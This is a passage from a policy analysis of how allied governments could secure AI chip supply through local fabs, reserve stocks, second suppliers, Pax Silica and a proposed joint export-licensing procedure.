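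The same arithmetic looks better for leading-edge chips, because each wafer is worth much more. Suppose governments pay half the cost of a €30 billion European fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, and in return can buy 10% of its output for ten years. Their €15 billion then secures 240,000 wafers over the decade, at €62,500 each on top of the purchase price. On the earlier assumptions a wafer yields nearly 23 accelerators, so the claim adds about €2,750 to the cost of each, which is modest next to the $35,000 price of a Blackwell. The claim would cover about 545,000 accelerators a year, more than most groups of governments could use, so they would need a right to resell. These figures also depend on the fab working, which is a large assumption because Europe has never run one at 3 nanometres.

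### What a local fab still has to import

A claim on wafers from Kumamoto or Dresden does not include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most advanced packaging is still done in Taiwan. During a blockade of Taiwan, a 3-nanometre wafer from Kumamoto might therefore still have to go there for packaging, even though the plant was meant to guard against such a blockade. A host country that pays for a leading-edge fab should also pay for packaging nearby, as the European Commission proposes and as Rapidus is trying to do in Hokkaido.

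Fabs also need constant supplies and repairs. Harithas notes that two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply most of the blank silicon wafers, while Merck and BASF in Germany make important chemicals. The machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturers' engineers. TSMC's foreign plants also depend on staff and process knowledge in Taiwan. If a blockade cut those links, a plant in Dresden might run normally for some weeks or months, but its yields would probably fall as it accumulated problems that only engineers in Taiwan knew how to solve.

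A local fab greatly reduces the risk of interruption because it keeps making wafers when shipping is disrupted, but it can bring new hazards. Earthquakes in April 2016 stopped Sony's image-sensor plant in Kumamoto, which did not return to its previous output until the end of July. A government that mainly fears a blockade may still prefer Kumamoto to Taiwan, but two plants in different regions would be better than one.

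A fab's location does much less to reduce licence risk, because American law still applies to the tools and software inside the plant, as it does at Rapidus. Washington can also stop the services that keep a fab running. When it restricted support for advanced Chinese plants in October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the memory maker YMTC within days. The United States is very unlikely to treat Germany or Japan this way. But a host that spent billions on a fab to escape American licensing would still need American help every week to run it.

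### Urenco, a jointly owned alternative

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel. In the 1960s most Western power companies depended on the US Atomic Energy Commission to enrich their uranium. All three countries were developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the useful form of uranium, but none wanted to pay for a full enrichment industry alone. They began talks in 1968, signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and set up Urenco in 1971. Commercial plants opened in England and the Netherlands in the second half of the 1970s.

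In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new uranium enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. This gave power companies a strong reason to sign long contracts with Urenco, which three European countries had founded to depend less on America, and those contracts helped it grow. Urenco now has around 30% of the world's enrichment capacity and runs a large plant in New Mexico, and American power companies partly depend on it.

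Ownership gave the governments control over the technology and the location of the plants. Power companies had to sign contracts for their fuel, much as a ministry would for chips from a jointly owned fab. Shared control also caused trouble. In 1978 the partners disagreed over a contract to supply Brazil, because the Dutch parliament wanted stricter safeguards than West Germany did. In the mid-1970s A.Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in developing a nuclear weapon. A joint chip company would need careful rules on who may see its technology and who may buy its products.

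Chips are a harder case. The three countries had invented their own centrifuges and did not need American machines, but a European or Japanese fab does need them. Enriched uranium of a given grade is the same whoever makes it, and a power company can store it for years. Urenco could also start small and add centrifuges as orders came in, whereas a leading-edge fab needs many billions before it sells its first wafer. Above all, centrifuges age slowly. Urenco's German plant opened in 1985 and is still running, but a chip venture that took as long as Urenco to get from first talks to commercial production would open with a process about three generations old.

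## Holding stocks and spare suppliers against a cut-off

Accelerators, like enriched uranium, can be stored for years, but each new generation makes them less useful. Unlike fuel, chips are not used up, so a country's installed accelerators keep running after a cut-off. A government therefore needs only enough in reserve to replace machines that break and to supply growth it cannot postpone.

### What has to keep running

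Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the systems where legal control matters more than price, including hospitals, electricity grids, water, railways, ports and telecoms. A ministry could start with that list and estimate each service's workload in its busiest hour. Suppose 50,000 doctors and nurses use an AI assistant at once, and each receives 30 tokens per second. If one accelerator can produce 5,000 tokens per second across many users, the service needs 300 accelerators.

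Breakdowns add to that number. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, and they projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than their work requires. At 20%, the hospital service needs 360 GPUs. But this margin mainly covers servers that come back after a restart, so it is a poor guide to how many spares to keep in a warehouse.

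The size of that stock depends on how many machines fail for good:

months of cover = 12 × reserve as a share of the fleet ÷ share of the fleet lost per year

A 10% reserve of spare chips lasts two years if 5% of the fleet fails permanently each year, but only four months if 30% does. The higher rate comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, and is based on the American supercomputer Titan. Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average, although later replacements did much better. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, many of which the vendor had to repair. If the vendor stopped making repairs and none of the failed machines returned to service, a 10% reserve would last two to five months.

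Most faults are less serious. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware. That is about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs, yet the job spent at least 95% of its time on useful training. A planner might assume permanent losses of 10% a year while repairs continue and 30% if they stop.

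Even at the worse rate, a large computing centre can keep essential services running for years without any stock. Suppose a centre has 27,500 accelerators, of which essential services need 6,000 and researchers use the rest. If 30% of the surviving machines fail each year, the centre will still have 6,000 working after more than four years.

### A 10% reserve for Noetra

Japan's Noetra, a company backed by 44 firms, is planning a cluster of that size to train AI models for robots and factories. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that the cluster will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, and 140 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* puts the GPUs in 382 racks of 72, so a 10% reserve would be 2,750 GPUs, or about 38 racks.

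Noetra's partners have not disclosed what they are paying, so the price here is an assumption. Morgan Stanley estimates $55,000 per Rubin GPU and $7.8 million for a full rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The rack price works out to about $108,000 per GPU, including the processors, memory, networking and cooling around it. Bernstein expects $9.1 million per rack, as Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. The $55,000 price is relevant to spare GPUs for existing racks, but a reserve that has to work on its own would need full racks.

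The yearly cost of holding the reserve is then:

annual cost = purchase price × (yearly loss of value + cost of capital) + storage

The loss of value is the hardest part to estimate. Cloud companies don't agree on it: CoreWeave writes off its GPUs over six years and Nebius over four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the cost of running AI models, uses three. These periods imply losses of 17%, 25% and 33% of the purchase price each year. With a 4% cost of capital and an assumed $3 million a year for a secure building, insurance and testing, the results are:

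| What the government buys | Purchase price | 17% loss | 25% loss | 33% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,750 GPUs at $55,000 | $151 million | $35 million | $47 million | $59 million |
| The same number in racks at $7.8 million | $298 million | $66 million | $89 million | $113 million |
| The same number in racks at $9.1 million | $348 million | $76 million | $104 million | $132 million |

Past resale prices support the lower loss estimates. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the price of Nvidia's 40-gigabyte A100 accelerator fell from $12,000 at its launch in May 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026, an average of about 14% of the original price per year. In their fitted curves, most of the fall comes after the third year, but they had no prices from the first three years, so the early part of each curve is a guess.

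Rents for old chips have been rising. H100 rents rose 35% in 2026, and the six-year-old A100 also cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues instead that there are too few buyers for all the chips that large companies will discard, and that a data centre short of electricity earns more by replacing old chips with efficient new ones. That has not happened during the shortage, but it could happen quickly in a slump, so 25% is a sensible rate for a budget.

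At that rate, sealed racks cost $89 million a year, or about $32,500 per unused GPU. This is poor value for Noetra, which could tolerate a few months' delay in training a robot model, but it may be worthwhile for the hospital service, where a 10% reserve is 36 accelerators and costs a little over $1 million a year.

### Putting the reserve to work

Spare accelerators can do useful work until an emergency. Nvidia recommends running 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack and keeping eight as spares or for low-priority jobs that can stop at any time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. If Noetra follows that advice, it will hold back 3,056 GPUs across its 382 racks, more than the 10% reserve. But those GPUs already cover everyday faults, so an operator that also counts them as its emergency reserve could find them in use when it needs them.

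Suppose Noetra instead installs the 38 extra racks and lends them to researchers. Depreciation and capital still cost $86 million a year. Electricity for 14 megawatts adds about $18 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and maintenance adds $9 million at the 3% rate in *Beyond Benchmarks*. If researchers keep the GPUs busy 80% of the time, the total is about $5.90 per GPU-hour, excluding the building, and research worth at least that much would cover these costs.

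A working reserve can also be brought into use faster than sealed racks. The operator can stop the research jobs and load a hospital's model within hours, whereas sealed racks first need installation, cooling and an unused 14-megawatt power connection. The researchers' contracts must allow for the interruption, and part of the reserve should be at a second site in case of fire or flood.

Retired machines make an even cheaper reserve. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia model from 2017, and used it for a year to run language models, including one with 70 billion parameters. An identical cluster would cost about $22,000 at March 2026 prices, less than half the price of one Rubin GPU. The old chips use far more electricity per token, which makes them a bad choice for daily use in most countries but matters little in an emergency lasting a few months. A ministry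 replacing its A100s could keep 2,750 of them and give up only about $5 million in resale value.

### What a stock leaves out

GPUs can't be used if the parts they depend on fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which broken network cards made jobs hang without an error message and faulty switches between GPUs stopped others. Spares for these parts are cheap compared with the GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches failed each month at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. At that rate, a cluster with 27,500 such links would have about 190 link failures a year. The store should also hold power supplies, pumps, drives and complete switches.

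Stockpiled parts cannot replace the manufacturer's software updates. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, a fatal bug in the drives' firmware (the software built into a device) caused a growing number of failures. Spare drives with the same firmware would have failed too. Updates are also needed to fix security holes in drivers. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule covers software and technology associated with the controlled chips, so a new licence requirement for a country could delay some updates along with new chips.

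The operator can prepare by keeping tested copies of all its software and training its own staff to replace trays and switches. It should also ask when the warranty starts. Warranties last around three years, so if the period begins at delivery, a rack that spends two years in storage has only about one year of cover left.

The right to use stockpiled chips can also change. In May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using, storing and servicing advanced chips, but only until further notice, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. The November rule's limit on serving restricted customers also covers chips a centre already has, though this should not be a problem for an ally that uses its reserve for its own hospitals.

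### Moving software to a second supplier

Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects a government against one company's faults or priorities. It does little to reduce the other risks, because AMD is also American, has TSMC make its accelerators, and needs the same scarce memory. A chip such as the Rebel100, which is designed and made in South Korea, would also help during a blockade of Taiwan, but US law still applies to it.

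The main obstacle to using either is software. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, attributes Nvidia's hold on its customers to CUDA more than to the chips. How much work a move takes depends on how the ministry's programs use CUDA:

- Models written in PyTorch usually run on AMD accelerators with few changes, while allied chips are easiest to use with popular models.

- For code written directly for CUDA, AMD offers a tool that translates much of it automatically, but the result often runs slowly until someone tunes it by hand.

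- Large jobs need a new plan for dividing work among chips, because memory sizes and connections differ.

- The ministry has to check the answers again. Chips round numbers slightly differently, and a medical regulator may want new tests before doctors use the system.

Independent tests in late 2024 showed how much immature software can slow a chip. On large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in AI, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second, or 47% of its rated speed. Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73%. The AMD chip's measured speed was 14% lower than the H100's, even though its rated speed was 32% higher. These results show that rated speeds can mislead, but AMD has since improved its software, so they don't predict how its current chips will perform.

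Moving to a second supplier's chips is possible. Researchers trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter language model for Finnish and English, on the AMD accelerators of the LUMI supercomputer. But they had planned the project, while a ministry that starts after a cut-off would be doing the same work in a crisis. It would do better to run a tenth of each essential service on the second supplier's chips all the time, which for the hospital assistant means about 36 accelerators' worth of work. The staff would then know the system, and the ministry would have its own measurements.

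### Chinese accelerators

US rules make it very risky for an ally to prepare to use Huawei's Ascend chips in case Washington stops supplying it. These chips would be the obvious fallback because they don't come from an American company or a Taiwanese factory. But BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns that anyone who uses an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without authorization may be breaking US law. BIS does not appear to have replaced the guidance.

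General Prohibition 10 of the US Export Administration Regulations forbids people to deal in an item when they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the regulations in connection with it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that Chinese companies probably designed their advanced chips with American software or had them made with American equipment, and so probably needed licences at several stages. Anyone who later buys, stores, finances, uses or services the chips may therefore also violate the regulations. This presumption covers all advanced accelerators from companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), not only Huawei's.

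A ministry cannot safely stockpile Ascend chips for emergencies because storing them is one of the prohibited activities. BIS allows companies to obtain a chip solely for technical evaluation, but this does not cover keeping a reserve. The prohibition also applies to people outside the United States, and the usual licence exceptions do not lift it, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

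A government could dispute this reading. BIS withdrew an early statement that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke US rules, and the Japanese compliance firm TIMEWELL points out that the guidance interprets an existing rule and is not a new law. But the published version still addresses companies abroad, and the penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would be the worst penalty for a ministry with Nvidia machines, because it could lose its main supply by preparing a backup. The threat would matter less to a country that Washington had already cut off completely, but by then it would be too late to build a stock quietly.

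Huawei processors would also pose a security risk, because Huawei would supply the firmware and updates, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Britain has ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, so putting Huawei processors in its hospitals would be hard to justify. Chinese officials have raised a similar worry about American chips. In July 2025 they questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there were any. An ally has to trust some company's firmware whichever chips it buys, but if it chose Huawei, its engineers would also have to move their software again, this time to Huawei's own programming platform.

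### A jointly held inventory

Brookings proposes that Japan, South Korea, European states and other middle powers jointly buy and maintain strategic inventories of advanced accelerators. Its example is Noetra, a project with strong Japanese data and engineering that still depends on American chips. Other proposed measures include support for Rapidus and Samsung and smaller AI models that need less computing power. Brookings expects these measures to make it harder for one supplier or government to halt the group's most important projects, but not to close the gap with the United States. It does not say how large the inventories should be or who would decide when to release them.

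Sharing a stock saves money when members have emergencies at different times. Suppose three states each face a 10% chance per year of needing 1,000 extra accelerators, because of a fire or a failed delivery, for example. If each holds its own stock, they need 3,000 in total. If the emergencies are independent, a joint stock of 2,000 falls short only when all three happen in the same year, a chance of one in a thousand. But a blockade of Taiwan or a broad American restriction would affect all three at once, so they would need the full 3,000.

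The location of a joint stock also matters, because sending accelerators from a German warehouse to Poland would be a re-export, and the United States might by then require a licence for it. Each member should therefore keep its share at home, or the group should install the accelerators and let members use them over a network. The members would also need a rule for dividing the stock if it cannot meet everyone's needs.

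Stockpiling can worsen the shortage it is meant to guard against. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open by August or September 2026. A reserve of 2,750 GPUs for Noetra would have little effect on that market, since it is about 0.01% of the high-end accelerators expected to ship in 2027. But if allied governments and companies bought a tenth of that year's output and stored a tenth of their purchases, they would take 260,000 accelerators out of use, enough for nine clusters like Noetra's, and other buyers might start hoarding in response.

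Building stocks during a shortage can raise prices, as it did with natural gas in the European Union in 2022. In June, with Russian deliveries falling, the EU required members to fill their gas stores to 80% by November. The stores helped Europe through the winter, but the rush to fill them added to demand, and in August the price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis.

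Members could avoid the worst effects of stockpiling on prices and other buyers by purchasing a small, fixed number of chips each year and stopping whenever prices rose above an agreed limit. The objection that reserves leave scarce chips idle is also much weaker for spare capacity that researchers use every day. Members could begin with the accelerators they are about to retire, which would take no chips from other buyers.

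## Agreeing access rules with the United States and other suppliers

A reserve helps a government wait out a refused licence. To make a refusal less likely, the government needs an agreement with the states that control chip exports. It could ask Washington to promise supply, join a coalition that Washington leads, or help build a licensing system in which several supplier states decide on licences together.

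| Agreement | Who decides on a sale | What binds them | What a refused buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral promise | US officials | A political pledge, often in return for investment | Ask its supplier to appeal inside the Commerce Department, or complain through diplomats |
| US-led coalition | US officials | A joint declaration | The same, and raise the case at coalition meetings |
| Joint licensing | The supplier states together | A treaty, or matching changes to each state's law | Appeal to a joint panel |

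The US process for appealing licence refusals is weak. BIS normally gives the exporter 20 days to respond before it refuses a licence, and the exporter has 45 days after a refusal to appeal to a senior Commerce official. The foreign buyer is not usually a party, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. A ministry that is denied accelerators therefore has almost no way to challenge the decision.

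### What the Gulf states promised and received

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have made the largest bilateral deals for chips. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the Emirates announced an AI partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary arrangement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

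In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to align their security rules with American ones. They had already announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, which its crown prince raised to almost $1 trillion that November. Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

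The chips came more slowly than the announcements:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | Microsoft installs the computing power of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates, under licences from the Biden administration |
| September 2025 | The Commerce Department licenses Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
| October 2025 | Bloomberg reports the first licences under the May deal, for American operators and not for G42 |
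| November 2025 | The department authorises up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, with security and reporting conditions |

G42's authorisation came six months after the deal and covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 would have received under the reported arrangement. The authorisation only set a maximum, and G42 still had to get the chips from Nvidia during a shortage. Microsoft's 21,500 is the most reliable public figure for computing power that had arrived, and it predates the deal.

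The November 2026 rule exempts deals in the Emirates from licensing if they involve only preapproved entities. This puts part of a political bargain into a regulation, which is more than most countries have achieved. But American officials choose the entities and can remove them, and an Abu Dhabi university that is not preapproved still has to apply for a licence. Saudi Arabia remains on the older list of countries that need licences.

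The European Union made a vaguer deal. In a joint statement of August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States. At $35,000 each, that is about 1.1 million accelerators, over four times what the seven planned gigafactories need at their minimum sizes. The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once the requirements were in place. The EU ended up in court with AstraZeneca over a vaccine contract that similarly committed the seller only to its best efforts.

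A government negotiating its own deal should therefore care less about the headline than about four details: how many chips BIS will approve, by what date it will decide on each application, how much notice it will give before changing the terms, and whether investment pledges lapse if the chips don't arrive. A smaller ally could release its investment in stages, as each batch of accelerators arrives.

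A bilateral agreement with Washington does not improve a buyer's place in Nvidia's queue unless Nvidia also signs a commitment, and it does not keep shipping routes open. The Iran war stopped traffic in the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Accelerators usually travel by air, but much of the heavy equipment for a data centre does not.

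### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* reports that the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 as the ninth signatory.

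The EU joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, at the same ceremony as Germany and Greece (ABC Color, *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece*, 2026). The European Commission's online notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), mentions better coordination and new opportunities for European business, but no commitment to supply chips.

Sources differ slightly on how many members Pax Silica has. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gave 24 in June, a figure still in general use in September, while ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan has taken part without signing, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, so the 25th signatory is probably the EU.

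Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the short founding declaration with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration comes closest to a supply commitment when it says signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It sets no quantities or dates, and no procedure for a member that gets nothing. The signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's rules on sensitive technologies. A member that follows the text may therefore end up helping to enforce American controls without gaining a firmer right to American chips.

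Membership brings some practical help. The Atlantic Council describes "concierge" services for members that want to buy American AI products. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs the initiative, has announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up the handling of members' high-value cargo, at first through Panama. ARY News' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* reports a Senate proposal for a $500 million fund to subsidise allied governments' purchases of American technology. If Congress approved the fund and the State Department spent all of it on accelerators at full price, it would buy about 14,000.

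None of this changes who needs a licence. On 15 November 2026, Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, joined the United States and eight other members in signing a further declaration, which VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes as a shared security framework for AI supply chains. The new BIS rule, released at about the same time and in force from 19 November, put Singapore under a licence requirement for advanced chips. Israel also signed the declaration, and in the same week TSMC could no longer ship its unlisted chip designers' accelerators without a licence.

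The November signatories plan five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs" (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later. These governments could use the working groups to request terms such as 90 days' notice before Washington puts a member under a new licence requirement. The Emirates appear to want something similar. Their assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

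Bean supports Pax Silica but lists the usual criticisms: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Helberg regards its lack of formal procedures as an advantage, and called the initiative "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). That may well suit investment projects, but a buyer who has been refused a licence would benefit from some formal procedures.

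### The draft letter of August 2026

Joining Pax Silica has few drawbacks today, but it could limit which other groups a member may join. In August, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a separate AI statement from June. The drafters wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They were almost certainly referring to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and Pax Silica.

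The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment.

The term "duplicative" might one day cover allies' own schemes. A buyers' pool such as the EU's gigafactory tender should be safe, because it buys American chips and accepts American rules. A licensing body that could approve a sale over Washington's objection would fit the term much better, because it would do the same job as BIS and sometimes decide differently. Allies that want such a body would do better to propose it inside Pax Silica, with the United States as a member, than to set it up separately.

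### What allies' own export laws allow

The supplier states already have some power over chips and chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from another Washington think tank, compares their laws as they stood in early 2025. Its main finding is that allies can generally put advanced chips and machines on their own control lists, but lack most of the other tools that BIS uses:

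| Power | United States | Allied supplier states |
|---|---|---|
| Put a product under licence | Yes | Yes. The Netherlands did so for chipmaking machines in 2023 under an EU rule on public security, and Japan for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law |
| Reach goods made abroad | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |
| Name companies that may not buy | Yes, through the Entity List | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in a narrower form; EU states have to use sanctions |
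| Stop citizens from helping a foreign chip plant | Yes | Only for weapons of mass destruction under export law, though South Korea and Taiwan use other laws |

Taiwan has since gone further and put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its list of restricted companies in June 2025.

These gaps have had visible effects. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where Japanese law did not apply. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking machines in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September respectively. China's imports of these machines rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS.

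The older international arrangements are too slow to help. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires unanimity among its 42 members, including Russia, and adding an item to its control list can take up to three years.

Other supplier countries' export controls only let them block exports. The Dutch government can stop an ASML machine from leaving the Netherlands, but it cannot authorise Nvidia to ship chips when US law forbids it. A joint licensing system therefore needs a change in US law, no matter how many other governments join.

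### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed the best-known version of a shared regime in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which suppliers may export nuclear material only to states that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the most powerful AI systems, and the parties to a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of top AI chips only to states that meet those standards.

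The proposal has four stages. The first gives chips unique identifiers and sets up a registry of their owners, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second adds a chain of custody, backed by random audits, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. In the third, the parties require security features on the chips themselves. They withhold chips from states outside the system only in the fourth stage.

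Belfield thinks five producers would be enough to run such an arrangement: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He admits it could encourage smuggling, antagonise China and create an unfair divide between states, and he expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it.

Belfield wants to keep dangerous AI systems from being trained in secret, so he pays more attention to standards and tracking than to how the suppliers would settle a disputed sale. The rule that a state in good standing may import chips is the useful part for a buyer. At present Germany can buy chips because BIS has not put it on a list. Under Belfield's agreement, it could show that it meets a standard. But the standard would also cover what Germany does with the chips, including how its companies test their AI models, and a government that joined for security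 of supply might come to resent that.

### A licence procedure with a deadline

A system that allied buyers could rely on would need more detail. Suppose the five producers agree on the following rules:

1. The common list. The members control the same chips, using the performance thresholds that BIS uses now, and exclude the same customers. They review both lists once a year.

2. The application. The exporter files once, in its own country. The file names the buyer, its ultimate owner, the site and the intended users, and all five licensing offices see it on the same day.

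3. The deadline. The members have 30 days, with one extension of 30 days for specific questions. If nobody objects in time, the exporter may ship. American agencies already work to a 90-day limit under a 1995 executive order, but the clock stops whenever they ask for more information.

4. The vote. One objection triggers a discussion, and two objections block the sale. A member that objects has to give its reasons in writing.

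5. The appeal. A refused buyer can go to a panel of three, whose members hold security clearances from all five states. It decides within another 30 days.

6. Guaranteed access. Chips for use inside a member state, by customers who are not on the excluded list, need no licence. Members give a year's notice before they change this, and let signed orders go ahead.

The voting rule greatly affects how many applications are blocked. CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, required unanimity for exceptions to its embargo. If each of five members independently objects to 5% of applications, a unanimity rule blocks 1 – 0.95⁵, or about 23% of them. If two objections are needed to block an application, the figure drops to about 2%. Real objections would cluster around the same doubtful buyers, which narrows the gap, but any single member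 with a grudge or a backlog could still hold up a unanimous system.

The common list should also cover chip designers. A French designer that its own government has vetted could then count as approved in Washington, Taipei and Seoul, and its foundry would not depend on BIS answering within 180 days. This would be the easiest part to adopt first, because BIS already gives automatic status to designers in friendly countries until the end of 2026.

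Guaranteed access protects only members, so buyer states such as Germany and Poland would want to join as members without the power to block sales. They could accept the same lists and inspections as the producers and elect one person to the appeal panel.

### When Washington objects and the others approve

Suppose a Thai ministry orders 20,000 Nvidia accelerators for a public computing centre. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan approve. The United States objects because it suspects that a company that will rent part of the centre is Chinese-owned. Under the rules above, the sale goes ahead because only one country objects.

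Whether the accelerators ship depends on American law. If Washington has written the joint procedure into the EAR, Nvidia can rely on the vote. BIS could do this with a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. In September 2024 it created such an exception for some quantum and chipmaking items sent to countries with controls equivalent to its own. If Washington has only signed a declaration, Nvidia would break the law by shipping, even with the four approvals.

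Ordering the Korean Rebel100 instead would not get round the objection, because US law covers that chip too.

No procedure can force the United States to allow an export it has decided to stop. Even a licence exception offers limited security, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can amend its rules overnight and without consultation. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon, but the president would still have emergency powers over trade, and two-thirds of the Senate seems unlikely to vote to let South Korea and the Netherlands overrule the Commerce Department.

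A limited veto has a better chance. France and Germany agreed on one in 2019 for weapons they develop together. Neither may oppose the other's export unless it affects the objecting country's direct interests or national security, and any objection must come within two months. Under a similar rule for chips, Washington could block the Thai sale on its own, but only if a cabinet member signed a written finding within the deadline. The appeal panel would examine the evidence. If it was not convinced, the veto would lapse after 90 days unless the president personally renewed it.

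This might well produce a sensible result in the Thai case. The panel could find the suspicion reasonable and approve the sale provided the tenant is excluded. The ministry would then get its chips some months late, whereas under today's rules it would be refused and perhaps never learn about the tenant.

Washington would be giving up some discretion and would want something in return. The obvious offer is to close the gaps that CSIS found. American controls would work better if European states could bar named companies from buying, and if Japan and the Netherlands stopped their engineers from servicing advanced Chinese plants. That exchange seems fair, though several parliaments would need years to pass the necessary legislation before any accelerators could ship under it.

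### Would more routes mean more diversion?

A serious objection to letting more offices approve chip sales is that smugglers would have more offices to deceive. They have already moved large numbers of chips under the existing system, although the total is very uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

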